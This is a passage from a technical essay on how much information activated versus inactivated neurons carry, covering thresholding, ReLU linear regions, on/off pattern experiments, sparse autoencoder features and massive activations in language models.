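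Recordings from salamander retinas show the same asymmetry. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues, in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, played films of natural scenes to the retinas and measured how much the electrical pulses, or spikes, of 204 cells revealed about the film. A single spike conveyed 3.6 bits on average, while 20 milliseconds of silence conveyed 0.011 bits. The cells fired about 1.2 times a second, so about 2.4% of 20-millisecond windows contained a spike.

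For every cell, Schneidman and colleagues found a second cell whose silence conveyed more information when paired with the first cell's spike than the spike and the silence did separately. The first cell might spike after several events in the film, and the second cell's silence ruled some of them out. Similarly, if an artificial neuron responds to two kinds of input, a second neuron being off could rule out one of them.

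We therefore cannot add the bits from separate neurons. If two neurons always switch together and each carries 0.47 bits, the pair also carries only 0.47 bits. A pair can also carry more information than the sum of what each neuron carries alone. In an example from Wibral and colleagues, a target is on when exactly one of two neurons is on. If all four combinations of neuron states are equally likely, neither neuron alone carries any information about the target, but the pair determines it.

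### Information about the input and about its class

A fake-face detector has to classify a photograph as real or fake, not identify which photograph it is. The next example has 500 real and 500 fake inputs, all equally likely. Each of the three neurons carries 0.47 bits of information about which input the network received.

| Neuron | Inputs that activate it | Inputs that leave it inactivated | Average bits about the class |
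|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 real, 50 fake | 450 real, 450 fake | 0 |
| B | 100 fake | 500 real, 400 fake | 0.11 |
| C | 500 real, 400 fake | 100 fake | 0.11 |

A's state is useless for the task, although A activates as rarely as B. B and C are equally useful, but B indicates a fake by switching on and C by switching off. A detector that used only activated neurons would therefore pick up B's clearest signal and miss C's.

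When the two classes are not equally common, which state is more informative can depend on the measure used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are fake, and a neuron is activated on 50 of the fakes and 50 of the real inputs. When it is on, the chance of a fake rises from 10% to 50%. Wibral and colleagues describe two measures for a single response, both due to DeWeese and Meister. Specific surprise measures how far the probabilities move, and here it is 0.74 bits when the neuron is on and 0.02 when it is off. Specific information measures how much uncertainty disappears, and it is −0.53 bits when the neuron is on and 0.16 when it is off. The first value is negative because uncertainty increases when an input that was 90% likely to be real becomes equally likely to be real or fake.

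Both measures average to the same mutual information, 0.09 bits, so the average for the neuron does not depend on which measure is used. A claim that the activated state carries more information is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure. As Wibral and colleagues stress, the average does depend on the set of inputs, so a neuron that separates two classes in one collection of photographs may be uninformative in another.

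### The activated and inactivated sets

If all the neurons in a monitored layer are known, the list of activated neurons determines the list of inactivated ones, and vice versa. In a layer of neurons A to F, for example, if B, D and E are activated, then A, C and F are inactivated. The two sets therefore carry exactly the same information about the input, its class and anything else.

The number of activated neurons in a layer also determines the number of inactivated ones. If 120 of a layer's 500 neurons are activated, the other 380 are inactivated. *FakeSpotter* gives its classifier the number of activated neurons in each layer, but the number of inactivated ones would work equally well. A classifier that multiplies each count by a weight could make the same decisions from the inactivated counts if the signs of its weights were reversed and its bias adjusted.

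Any advantage of activated neurons must therefore lie in individual rare events, as above, or in their output values. With ReLU and a threshold of zero, the values do favour activated neurons. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, write the outputs of a layer as a set of conditions on its input **x**. For a neuron with weights **a**, bias *b* and output *y*, the condition is:

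$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = y \ \text{ if } y > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b \le 0 \ \text{ if } y = 0$$

An activated neuron gives an equation that the input must satisfy, while an inactivated one gives only an inequality. In a small example network from Sun and colleagues, three neurons compute 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, −2*x*<sub>2</sub> and −*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> before ReLU. If the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, two neurons are activated, and their equations have a single solution, the input (0, 1). If the outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0, the only equation is 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, and its solutions form an infinite line. The inequalities from the two inactivated neurons exclude nearly all of this line, leaving only the short segment between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.125, 0).

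*Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) shows that a layer loses no information about inputs from an open or convex set, meaning that any two different inputs give different outputs, if the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space for every input. A neuron whose sum is exactly zero counts as active here. The condition requires at least as many active neurons for each input as the input has numbers. A layer without biases that must do this for all possible inputs needs at least twice that many neurons in total, because reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of every sum. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives constructions that reach this minimum.

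A layer with far too few neurons can give different inputs identical outputs. Behrmann and colleagues trained a digit classifier whose first layer had 100 ReLU neurons, although each image has 784 pixels. They then altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6 and, separately, like a 4, without changing any of the first layer's outputs. Later layers receive only those outputs, so no monitor placed anywhere after the input could tell the three images apart.

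The argument from output values is weaker when the threshold is above zero. An inactivated neuron may then output 0.2 or 0.7, and either value gives an equation, just as an activated neuron's output does. A method that ignores values below its threshold therefore discards information.

### What thresholding can and cannot do

Replacing outputs with on/off labels cannot add information about the class. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function *t* computed from *X* alone,

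$$I(t(X);\,Y) \le I(X;\,Y)$$

Here *X* is the neurons' outputs, *Y* is the class and *t* is the thresholding. The inequality also applies to counting, ranking and top-k selection, so no feature that a detector extracts from a layer can carry more information about the class than the layer's complete outputs.

Such features can still be easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by fixing the kinds of model an observer may use. It defines usable information as how much, on average, seeing the data improves the best predictions these models can make. Processing the data can increase its usable information. For example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a text classifier can use only the decrypted text.

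A small example shows how thresholding could help in the same way. Suppose one neuron outputs 0.1 and 0.2 on two real inputs and 1 and 100 on two fakes. These outputs already determine the class exactly, but a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average still makes an error. The averages are 0.15 and 50.5, so it mistakes the fake with output 1 for a real input. With a threshold of 0.75, the outputs become 0, 0, 1 and 1, the averages become 0 and 1, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

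The benefit depends on where the threshold falls. If it were 2 instead of 0.75, the fake input with an output of 1 would get the same label as the real inputs, and no classifier could then tell them apart. Thresholding at 0.75 would also fail if the real inputs gave outputs of 1.0 and 1.2 and the fakes gave 1.6 and 1.8, because all four would count as activated.

Limited training data can strengthen the case for simple features. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound grows with the flexibility of the permitted models and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. For one family of linear models, it also grows with the square of the largest possible size of the input. On/off labels limit that size because each is 0 or 1, but dividing all the outputs by a large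 constant would limit it too. Whether the simplicity gained by thresholding outweighs the information lost therefore has to be tested, and the answer can differ between detectors.

### On/off patterns and linear regions

The strongest theoretical reason to record on/off patterns comes from the structure of ReLU networks. For a given input, each ReLU in effect multiplies its sum by 1 or by 0. Once the on/off pattern is known, all these multipliers are known, and only multiplications by fixed numbers and additions remain. A chain of such steps is a single linear function plus a constant. Behrmann and colleagues write it as

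$$F(\mathbf{x}) = A_P\,\mathbf{x} + b_P, \qquad A_P = A^{L} D^{L-1} A^{L-1} \cdots D^{1} A^{1}$$

where *A<sup>k</sup>* contains the weights of layer *k*, and *D<sup>k</sup>* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each activated neuron in that layer and a 0 for each inactivated one.

Suppose Sun and colleagues' three neurons feed one output through weights of 2, 1 and −1. On every input that activates the first and third neurons but not the second, the output is 2(4*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − (−*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), or 9*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. If the third neuron is also inactivated, the output is 8*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. The inactivated neurons matter as much as the activated ones here, because switching either kind changes the function.

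Inputs that share an activation pattern form a region of the input space, and much of the research on these regions has counted them. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces this work to Pascanu et al. and Montúfar et al. (2014), who found that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that actual networks have far fewer regions than the maximum possible. They counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of digit classifiers. The number was roughly half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. A network with 60 neurons in three layers had about 1,800 regions in a slice, although 60 on/off labels allow more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations.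 The complete input space has far more regions than one slice, but within the slice the neurons' states depend so heavily on one another that the 60 labels together can carry at most about 11 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,800.

Hanin and Rolnick also point out that although a pattern fixes the linear function, different patterns can have the same function. For example, if all the neurons in one layer are off, the next layer receives only zeros, so the output is constant whatever the pattern in the earlier layers.

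The pattern also does not determine the input or the output. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce the same pattern but different outputs, 1 and 2. This ambiguity may matter less for real data, since He and colleagues found that in almost all their trained networks, hardly any two training examples shared a region. If each of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits has a unique pattern, that pattern carries log<sub>2</sub> 60,000, or about 15.9, bits of information about which image it is. The digit accounts for at most 3.3 of those bits. Uniqueness alone would not help a classifier with new images, whose patterns were not in its training data. But patterns from the same class also tended to be similar, and simple classifiers could use this similarity.

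All of this depends on using ReLU, or a similar function made of two straight pieces, with a threshold of zero. GELU is curved, so a GELU network isn't linear even when the sign of every neuron's sum is fixed. At a threshold of 0.75, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0.2 and one that outputs 0 both count as inactivated, but only the first passes small changes in its sum to the next layer. The layer-mean threshold in *FakeSpotter* and *DeepSonar* is also above zero in any ReLU layer that ever produces a nonzero output, so the resulting patterns do not determine which linear function the network applies.

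## Experiments that keep only the on/off state of neurons

Thresholding cannot add information about an input's class, but we can't work out from theory how much it removes in a trained network. Researchers have measured the loss by keeping only the on/off pattern and checking how well the network or a separate classifier still recognises inputs. Most of these experiments compare on/off patterns with full output values, not activated neurons with inactivated ones, because an on/off pattern includes both.

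### Replacing a layer's outputs

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, altered trained image classifiers one layer at a time. They left every output of zero unchanged, gave all the activated neurons in the layer the same value, and ran the rest of the network as usual. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is a neuron's output after ReLU, and *o*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) is 1 when that output is above zero and 0 otherwise, the new value is

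$$\tilde{o}(a_i) = o(a_i)\cdot\frac{\mu_a}{\mu_o}$$

Here *μ<sub>o</sub>* is the number of activated neurons in the layer. The paper doesn't define *μ<sub>a</sub>*, but the scaling makes sense if it is the layer's total output, so that each activated neuron outputs their average. The six-neuron layer used earlier has outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, which add up to 6.0. After the replacement, neuron A would still output 0 and the other five would each output 1.2.

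The inactivated neurons keep their exact outputs, so any fall in accuracy comes from erasing the differences among the activated neurons' outputs. The experiment therefore only compares binary values with full values, and cannot show whether activated or inactivated neurons contribute more.

Jung and colleagues used five networks. Two were small networks with five convolutional layers, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other three were the standard classifiers VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs. They did not retrain any network after the replacement, so accuracy could fall because the pattern lacked information or because the later layers couldn't use the unfamiliar values. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on the information in the pattern.

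In both small networks, accuracy fell in the middle layers and recovered at the last convolutional layer, where the CIFAR-10 network performed almost as well as with its original outputs. From the accuracy on MNIST, Jung and colleagues estimate that the on/off patterns of the first and last convolutional layers held more than 90% of the information needed for classification. In VGG16, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer, but the last layer's pattern again preserved much of the accuracy.

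In the small networks, accuracy was higher when a smaller share of neurons was activated. We would expect this if patterns become less informative when most neurons are on, since a layer with every neuron on would have the same pattern for every input. The layer's position may also matter. Errors introduced in a middle layer pass through several more layers that training has tuned to exact values, while errors introduced in the last convolutional layer of a small network pass through only one.

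The second replacement in the study was the path count, the number of routes from the input to a neuron that pass only through activated neurons and nonzero weights. A neuron fed by three activated neurons, each with nine active connections to the input, has a path count of 27. Path counts preserved more accuracy than on/off labels on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10 or in VGG16, where they did worse in some layers. Jung and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to a high correlation between path counts and the size of neurons' sums before ReLU. Their figures support this in only one of the five layers, where the rank correlation is 0.40. In the other four, it is between −0.08 and 0.07.

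Jung and colleagues also tested whether on/off patterns can locate objects. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, maps the parts of an image that favour a given class. They joined four photographs into a square and checked whether the map for each photograph's class pointed to the correct quarter. Maps made from the on/off pattern of the last convolutional layer were right slightly more often than maps made from its full outputs in all three ImageNet networks, for example 97.7% against 95.9% in GoogLeNet. Full outputs did better in a second test, which altered pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracked the network's accuracy.

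Jung and colleagues conclude that networks rely on the on/off pattern of their neurons to encode information, especially in the upper layers. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that later layers can often function with the pattern alone. They do not show that the original network makes no use of the activation values when they are available.

In an earlier experiment, *SHADE* (Blot, Robert and colleagues, 2018) replaced the ReLU in one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a function with only two possible outputs, then retrained the layers above it so they could adapt. The threshold was the average of the positive sums rather than zero, so the function also switched off neurons with weak positive sums. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

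| Network | Full outputs | Late layer binary | Middle layer binary | First layer binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer perceptron | 64.68 | 64.92 | 62.45 | 61.13 |
| AlexNet type | 83.25 | 82.71 | 82.38 | 82.01 |
| Inception | 91.34 | 91.41 | 90.88 | 90.21 |
| ResNet | 93.24 | 92.67 | 92.09 | 91.99 |

The largest loss is 3.55 percentage points. The two small gains may be noise, since the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The middle layers lose little here, which suggests that part of the drop Jung and colleagues found in middle layers came from not retraining, although the networks differ.

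Blot and colleagues take the result as evidence that most of the class information in each neuron fits into one binary variable. But they made a whole layer binary at once, and the pattern across hundreds of neurons can carry a lot of information even if each neuron has lost much of its own. Like Jung and colleagues, they compare binary values with full values and do not compare activated with inactivated neurons.

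### Classifying inputs by their on/off patterns

Another approach gives the network's on/off patterns to a separate classifier. Many such classifiers use the Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose state differs between two inputs. In the six-neuron layer, the original input leaves only A off and the input with A and E swapped leaves only E off, so their distance is 2. In Pei and colleagues' overlap experiment, the number of neurons activated by exactly one image of a pair is also a Hamming distance. Each of these neurons adds one to the distance regardless of which image activates it, so the measure gives activated and inactivated states equal weight.

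Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, applied this distance to face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They reduced the 512 outputs of their network's top hidden layer to on/off labels and tested these labels on 6,000 pairs of photographs. The first two rows below use a statistical model trained to compare faces, and the last uses only the Hamming distance. The error counts are calculated from the published accuracies.

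| Features and comparison | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full outputs, trained model | 98.70% | 78 |
| On/off labels, trained model | 97.67% | 140 |
| On/off labels, Hamming distance | 96.45% | 213 |

Sun, Wang and Tang conclude that whether neurons are activated matters more than their exact values. The on/off labels retain most of the useful information, but discarding the values increased the number of errors by about 80%. A loss of one percentage point in accuracy can be large for a detector that already makes few mistakes.

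He and colleagues classified digits, an easier task, with a nearest-neighbour method, which compares an image's on/off pattern with stored patterns and copies the label of the closest ones. With patterns from five convolutional networks, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached only about 50% with patterns from simple networks without convolution, but the networks themselves had similar accuracy. For four convolutional networks on the same dataset, He and colleagues describe the accuracy of logistic regression as "fairly good".

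The same study shows that a unique pattern for each image is not enough for good classification. An untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, but classifiers using these patterns performed poorly. In trained CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers, the first layer's patterns were also nearly all unique but worked poorly for classification, while the last layer's patterns worked about as well as those of the whole network.

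In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) found a similar change with depth using decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes/no questions. Here, each question was whether a particular neuron was on. They built one tree for each layer of a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, and averaged the results over three training runs.

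| Hidden layer | Different patterns among 55,000 training images | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

Networks of this width had test accuracies between 97.82% and 98.19%, so the on/off pattern of a deep layer was almost as useful as the whole network. With 196 possible patterns, that layer's patterns can carry at most 7.6 bits of information about which image the network received, compared with almost 15.7 bits for the first layer's. But the remaining information is mostly about the digit, and a very simple classifier can use it.

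Width also matters, because with only 20 neurons in each layer, images of different digits sometimes shared a pattern. In the fifth layer of one such network, four oddly written 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 images of a 3, so no classifier could separate them using the pattern alone. Mouton and Davel compare their trees with the complete network, not with trees built from the same layer's full outputs, so the study is only an indirect comparison of binary and full values. It also doesn't compare activated with inactivated neurons, and its trees use both states.

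### Neurons that are off for a class

In the face study, Sun, Wang and Tang ranked the neurons by their average output on photographs of one person, then measured how well each neuron's output alone distinguished that person from everyone else. They repeated this for several people. Neurons at the top of the ranking, which were usually on for the person, separated the photographs well, and so did many at the bottom, which were usually off for that person but often on for others. Neurons in the middle separated them least well, because their outputs for the person and for everyone else overlapped. The study found the same pattern for attributes such as sex, age and hair.

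This is direct evidence that inactivated neurons can help tell inputs apart. The paper doesn't establish which of the two groups is better, because it gives no overall average for either. It also sorts neurons by their usual behaviour on a person, whereas a detector has to use their states on a single photograph.

The result fits the theory, because the average neuron in this network was on for about half of the photographs (26,565 of 46,594, or 57%). A neuron with exactly that rate gives more information about the input when it is off (1.22 bits) than when it is on (0.81 bits).

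*DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), on which Mouton and Davel build, describes a classifier that uses both states explicitly. For each neuron and class, it records the share of the class's training examples that activate the neuron. Given a new input, it estimates the probability of the neuron's state as this share if the neuron is on, or one minus the share if it is off. It then adds the logarithms of these estimates over all the neurons in a layer.

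Suppose a neuron is on for 90% of 3s and 20% of 8s. When it is on, the evidence favours a 3 by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. When it is off, the evidence is stronger and favours an 8 by 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1.

### Neurons that respond to several features

*DeepXplore* assumes that each neuron extracts a specific feature independently of the others. If so, an activated "Nose" neuron would show that the input contains a nose. Some neurons come close to this. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) examines binary units in an ImageNet classifier and describes some that seem to respond to dogs or car wheels. Some units were on for every image in certain classes and off for every image in others. Other units were less consistent, and some units seemed to respond to textures or shapes.

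Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, a property called polysemanticity. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, describe it as a fundamental limitation of early attempts to interpret networks neuron by neuron. If the "Nose" neuron also responds to headlights, we can't tell from its activation which of the two is present. Polysemanticity also makes neuron coverage harder to interpret, because the neuron would count as covered after a picture of a nose, even if no test included a headlight. The assumption that neurons' states are independent is also doubtful, because they depend strongly on one another in the networks that Hanin and Rolnick studied.

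Neurons that are each on for several digits can identify a digit in combination, even if none of them can do so alone. In the last layer of Mouton and Davel's digit classifier, one neuron was on only for 0s, while several others were on for a mixture of digits. If every neuron responded to just one digit, a decision tree might have to check nine neurons in turn to identify an image. If each neuron were on for a suitable half of the digits not yet ruled out, four checks would always be enough, since four on/off states have 16 possible combinations.

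### Binarised features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's outputs as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use them to get features with clearer meanings than individual neurons have. Gallifant and colleagues used autoencoders with between 16,000 and 131,000 features, choosing versions with about 100 active at a time. If 100 of 16,000 features are active and all are equally common, learning that a particular feature is on gives about 7.3 bits of information about the input, while learning that it is off gives about 0.01 bits. The claim that activated units carry more information is therefore much better supported for individual features this rare than for the neurons in the face study.

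Gallifant and colleagues tested whether on/off labels for these features are enough to classify text. They used features from Gemma 2, a family of language models, to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each feature, they added up its values over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text and set the label to 1 if the sum was greater than 1. A feature with a value of 0.3 on each of four tokens would count as activated, but a feature with a value of 0.9 on only one token would not.

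Classifiers trained on the binary labels did better than those trained on word frequencies or on the model's ordinary outputs for the last token. Classifiers trained on the full values of only the strongest features on each token sometimes did slightly better, but required more computation. These results show that binary features can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of discarding values, because the alternatives also differed in which features or tokens they used.

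Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and reached a less favourable conclusion. Adding classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results, and making the features binary did "not significantly help". They also note that Gallifant and colleagues combined features from many tokens but compared them only with ordinary classifiers that used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined autoencoder features over tokens, these beat a single-token classifier on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use several tokens. Some of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues found may therefore have come from using more of the text.

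Like both of those studies, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares binary with full values, here using autoencoders whose features are binary from the start. It notes that many ordinary features are interpretable only when strongly active, so a feature that is barely above zero may not mean what its label suggests. Forcing every feature to be 0 or 1 made the features easier to interpret but reproduced the layer's outputs less accurately. It also produced more features that were on extremely often and had no clear meaning. When the scores were adjusted for how often features were active, features with continuous values scored slightly better on interpretability. Quirke and colleagues suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate.

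The loss of accuracy in reproducing the outputs may depend on the design. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different training method and reports no significant difference in this accuracy from ordinary autoencoders.

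## Experiments that remove neurons by how active they are

Replacing outputs with on/off labels tests how much a network depends on exact values, but not which neurons it depends on. Researchers test the latter with ablation, in which they set chosen neurons to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, where leaving out weak outputs also saves computation.

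### Skipping weak outputs in language models

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer includes a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. In SwiGLU, the most common design in current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth activation function and multiplies the two results. The output of the block is then

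$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the output of neuron *i* and **w**<sub>i</sub> is the list of its outgoing weights. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, and the computer can skip it without reading **w**<sub>i</sub> from memory. The set of skipped neurons changes with every token. SwiGLU outputs are rarely exactly zero and can be negative, so these methods rank neurons by the absolute value of their outputs.

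Early methods relied on the exact zeros that ReLU produces. *Deja Vu* (2023) used small additional networks to predict which neurons a model could skip on each input. TEAL (2025) used a threshold chosen in advance on sample text instead of these networks, and set any value with a smaller magnitude to zero.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how many weak outputs different models can do without. Its rule keeps only as many of the largest outputs as it takes to reach a share *p* of the layer's total magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. The outputs of the six-neuron layer used earlier total 6.0, so with *p* = 0.8 the kept outputs must total at least 4.8. The rule would keep D, E and F, which total 5.2, and set the other three to zero.

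Szatkowski and colleagues applied the rule in every layer and looked for the largest share of outputs they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's original accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. The last column shows the result of applying the same rule to the gate values instead. (1B stands for a billion parameters.)

| Model | Neuron outputs removed | Gate values removed |
|---|---|---|
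| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% |

Larger models generally tolerated more removal, but the 3B version of Qwen2.5 reached 71.2%, more than the 32B version. The share also varied considerably between tasks, so an output that is unnecessary for one task may matter for another.

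Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, found a similar tolerance when they kept a fixed 30% of neurons, those with the largest outputs by absolute value. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. A model that guessed among *n* equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of *n*.

This first test computed every output before deciding which to discard, so it saved no computation. The practical version of *Prox* estimates the ranking with a low-compute approximation, then computes exact outputs for only the selected neurons. In one layer of an 8B model, the approximate and exact selections overlapped by about 82% on average.

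Liu and colleagues also explain that some earlier methods lose more quality because they rank neurons by only one of the two factors in *s<sub>i</sub>*. Ranking by the first factor, for example, wrongly places a neuron with factors of 5 and 0.01, whose output is 0.05, above one with factors of 1 and 1, whose output is 1. How active a neuron appears therefore depends on where in its computation researchers measure it.

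These results support the claim that neurons with larger outputs have more influence, at least when "larger" refers to absolute value and the neurons are taken as a group. Outgoing weights could reverse the ranking, as with Q in the earlier example, but evidently not often enough in these models to make the weak outputs important. Both studies, however, mainly compare different ways of choosing weak outputs. These comparisons don't show the effects of removing equal numbers of weak, strong and randomly chosen neurons, a test that the blocking operator in *DeepMutation* would have allowed.

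*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) includes a random control. It cuts some of the connections into each feed-forward neuron from earlier parts of the model. Cutting a random 25% noticeably worsened the model's predictions, while cutting the least relevant 25% barely changed them. This suggests that a model cannot lose an arbitrary quarter of these connections without harm. However, the study selected its non-random cuts by each connection's relevance to the receiving neuron, not by the size of the output.

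The results are also consistent with weak outputs carrying information about the input. Setting an output of 0.05 to zero changes it only slightly, and the neuron is still weak afterwards. Which outputs are set to zero depends on the input, so the later layers can still use the fact that these neurons were nearly off.

### Massive activations

A few extremely large values in language models show the clearest separation between influence and information. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these values in the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Each layer adds its results to this list, so an entry is a running total, not the output of a single neuron. The paper calls an entry massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

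In LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state for a short sentence has about 40,000 entries, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive entries always occur in the same two positions of a token's vector, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. For an entry of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

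Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these entries at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to a value too large for the computer to represent, and accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. But when they replaced the massive entries with their averages over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

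Replacing the massive entries with their averages from other texts removes any information they carry about the current text and keeps only their constant part. Performance did not change, so the model must rely almost entirely on the constant part of these entries. They work like the bias in a neuron's weighted sum.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table lists some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

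| Model | Unchanged | Massive entries set to zero | Massive entries set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Replacing the entries with their averages was harmless in all five models, which confirms that their variation between inputs hardly matters. The effect of setting them to zero ranged from ruinous to slight, so even an enormous value may have little influence. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged most. Damage tended to be worse where the values appeared suddenly in the early layers and disappeared suddenly near the end, but there were exceptions.

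In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) measured how little these values depend on the text. They put each token in the vocabulary in first position and checked whether massive values appeared. They did for 31,887 of 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B. If all tokens were equally likely, knowing whether massive values had appeared would give about 0.03 of the 15 bits needed to identify the first token. A monitor that recorded the two largest entries by magnitude at this position would list the same two for almost every text.

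The same study shows how a nearly constant value can have such a large effect. One or two early blocks add the massive values, which persist because later blocks usually add amounts hundreds of times smaller. Before each block, the model normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its overall size. For the first token, the massive entries account for nearly all of that size, so the division shrinks every other entry to almost nothing, and the result is nearly the same vector for any text.

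The model's attention heads, which let each token draw on earlier ones, can use this fixed vector as a default. Each head's weights over the tokens must sum to 1, and many heads put much of that weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that preventing the massive values from forming also removed the attention sinks.

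Later work disagrees about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch with different normalisation methods. With the standard method, the largest value reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Three alternatives reduced the largest value to between 92 and 520, and perplexity ranged from 9.8 to 10.0. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations substitute for missing bias parameters and do not form if the designers supply those parameters. Owen and colleagues found that this remedy fails in some models. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small language models had a separate protected channel for their answers, and the massive values formed inside that channel.

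Even where they form, their extreme consistency may not be ideal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results on several tasks after partly relaxing that consistency. The damage from an ablation therefore measures how much one trained network depends on a value, but a network with a different design may do the same job without it.

Massive activations can also affect whether other neurons are on or off. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied ViT Tiny, a transformer that classifies images, and two transformers that predict text. They set the largest four or six activations to zero, then did the same with an equal number chosen at random. They also counted how many neurons' sums changed sign within a small neighbourhood of each input.

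| Model and number removed | Accuracy: unchanged | Largest removed | Random removed | Sign changes: unchanged | Largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, 4 | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% | 47.6 | 62.0 |
| GPT, 4 | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% | 11.7 | 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M, 6 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 40.6% | 2,483 | 3,256 |

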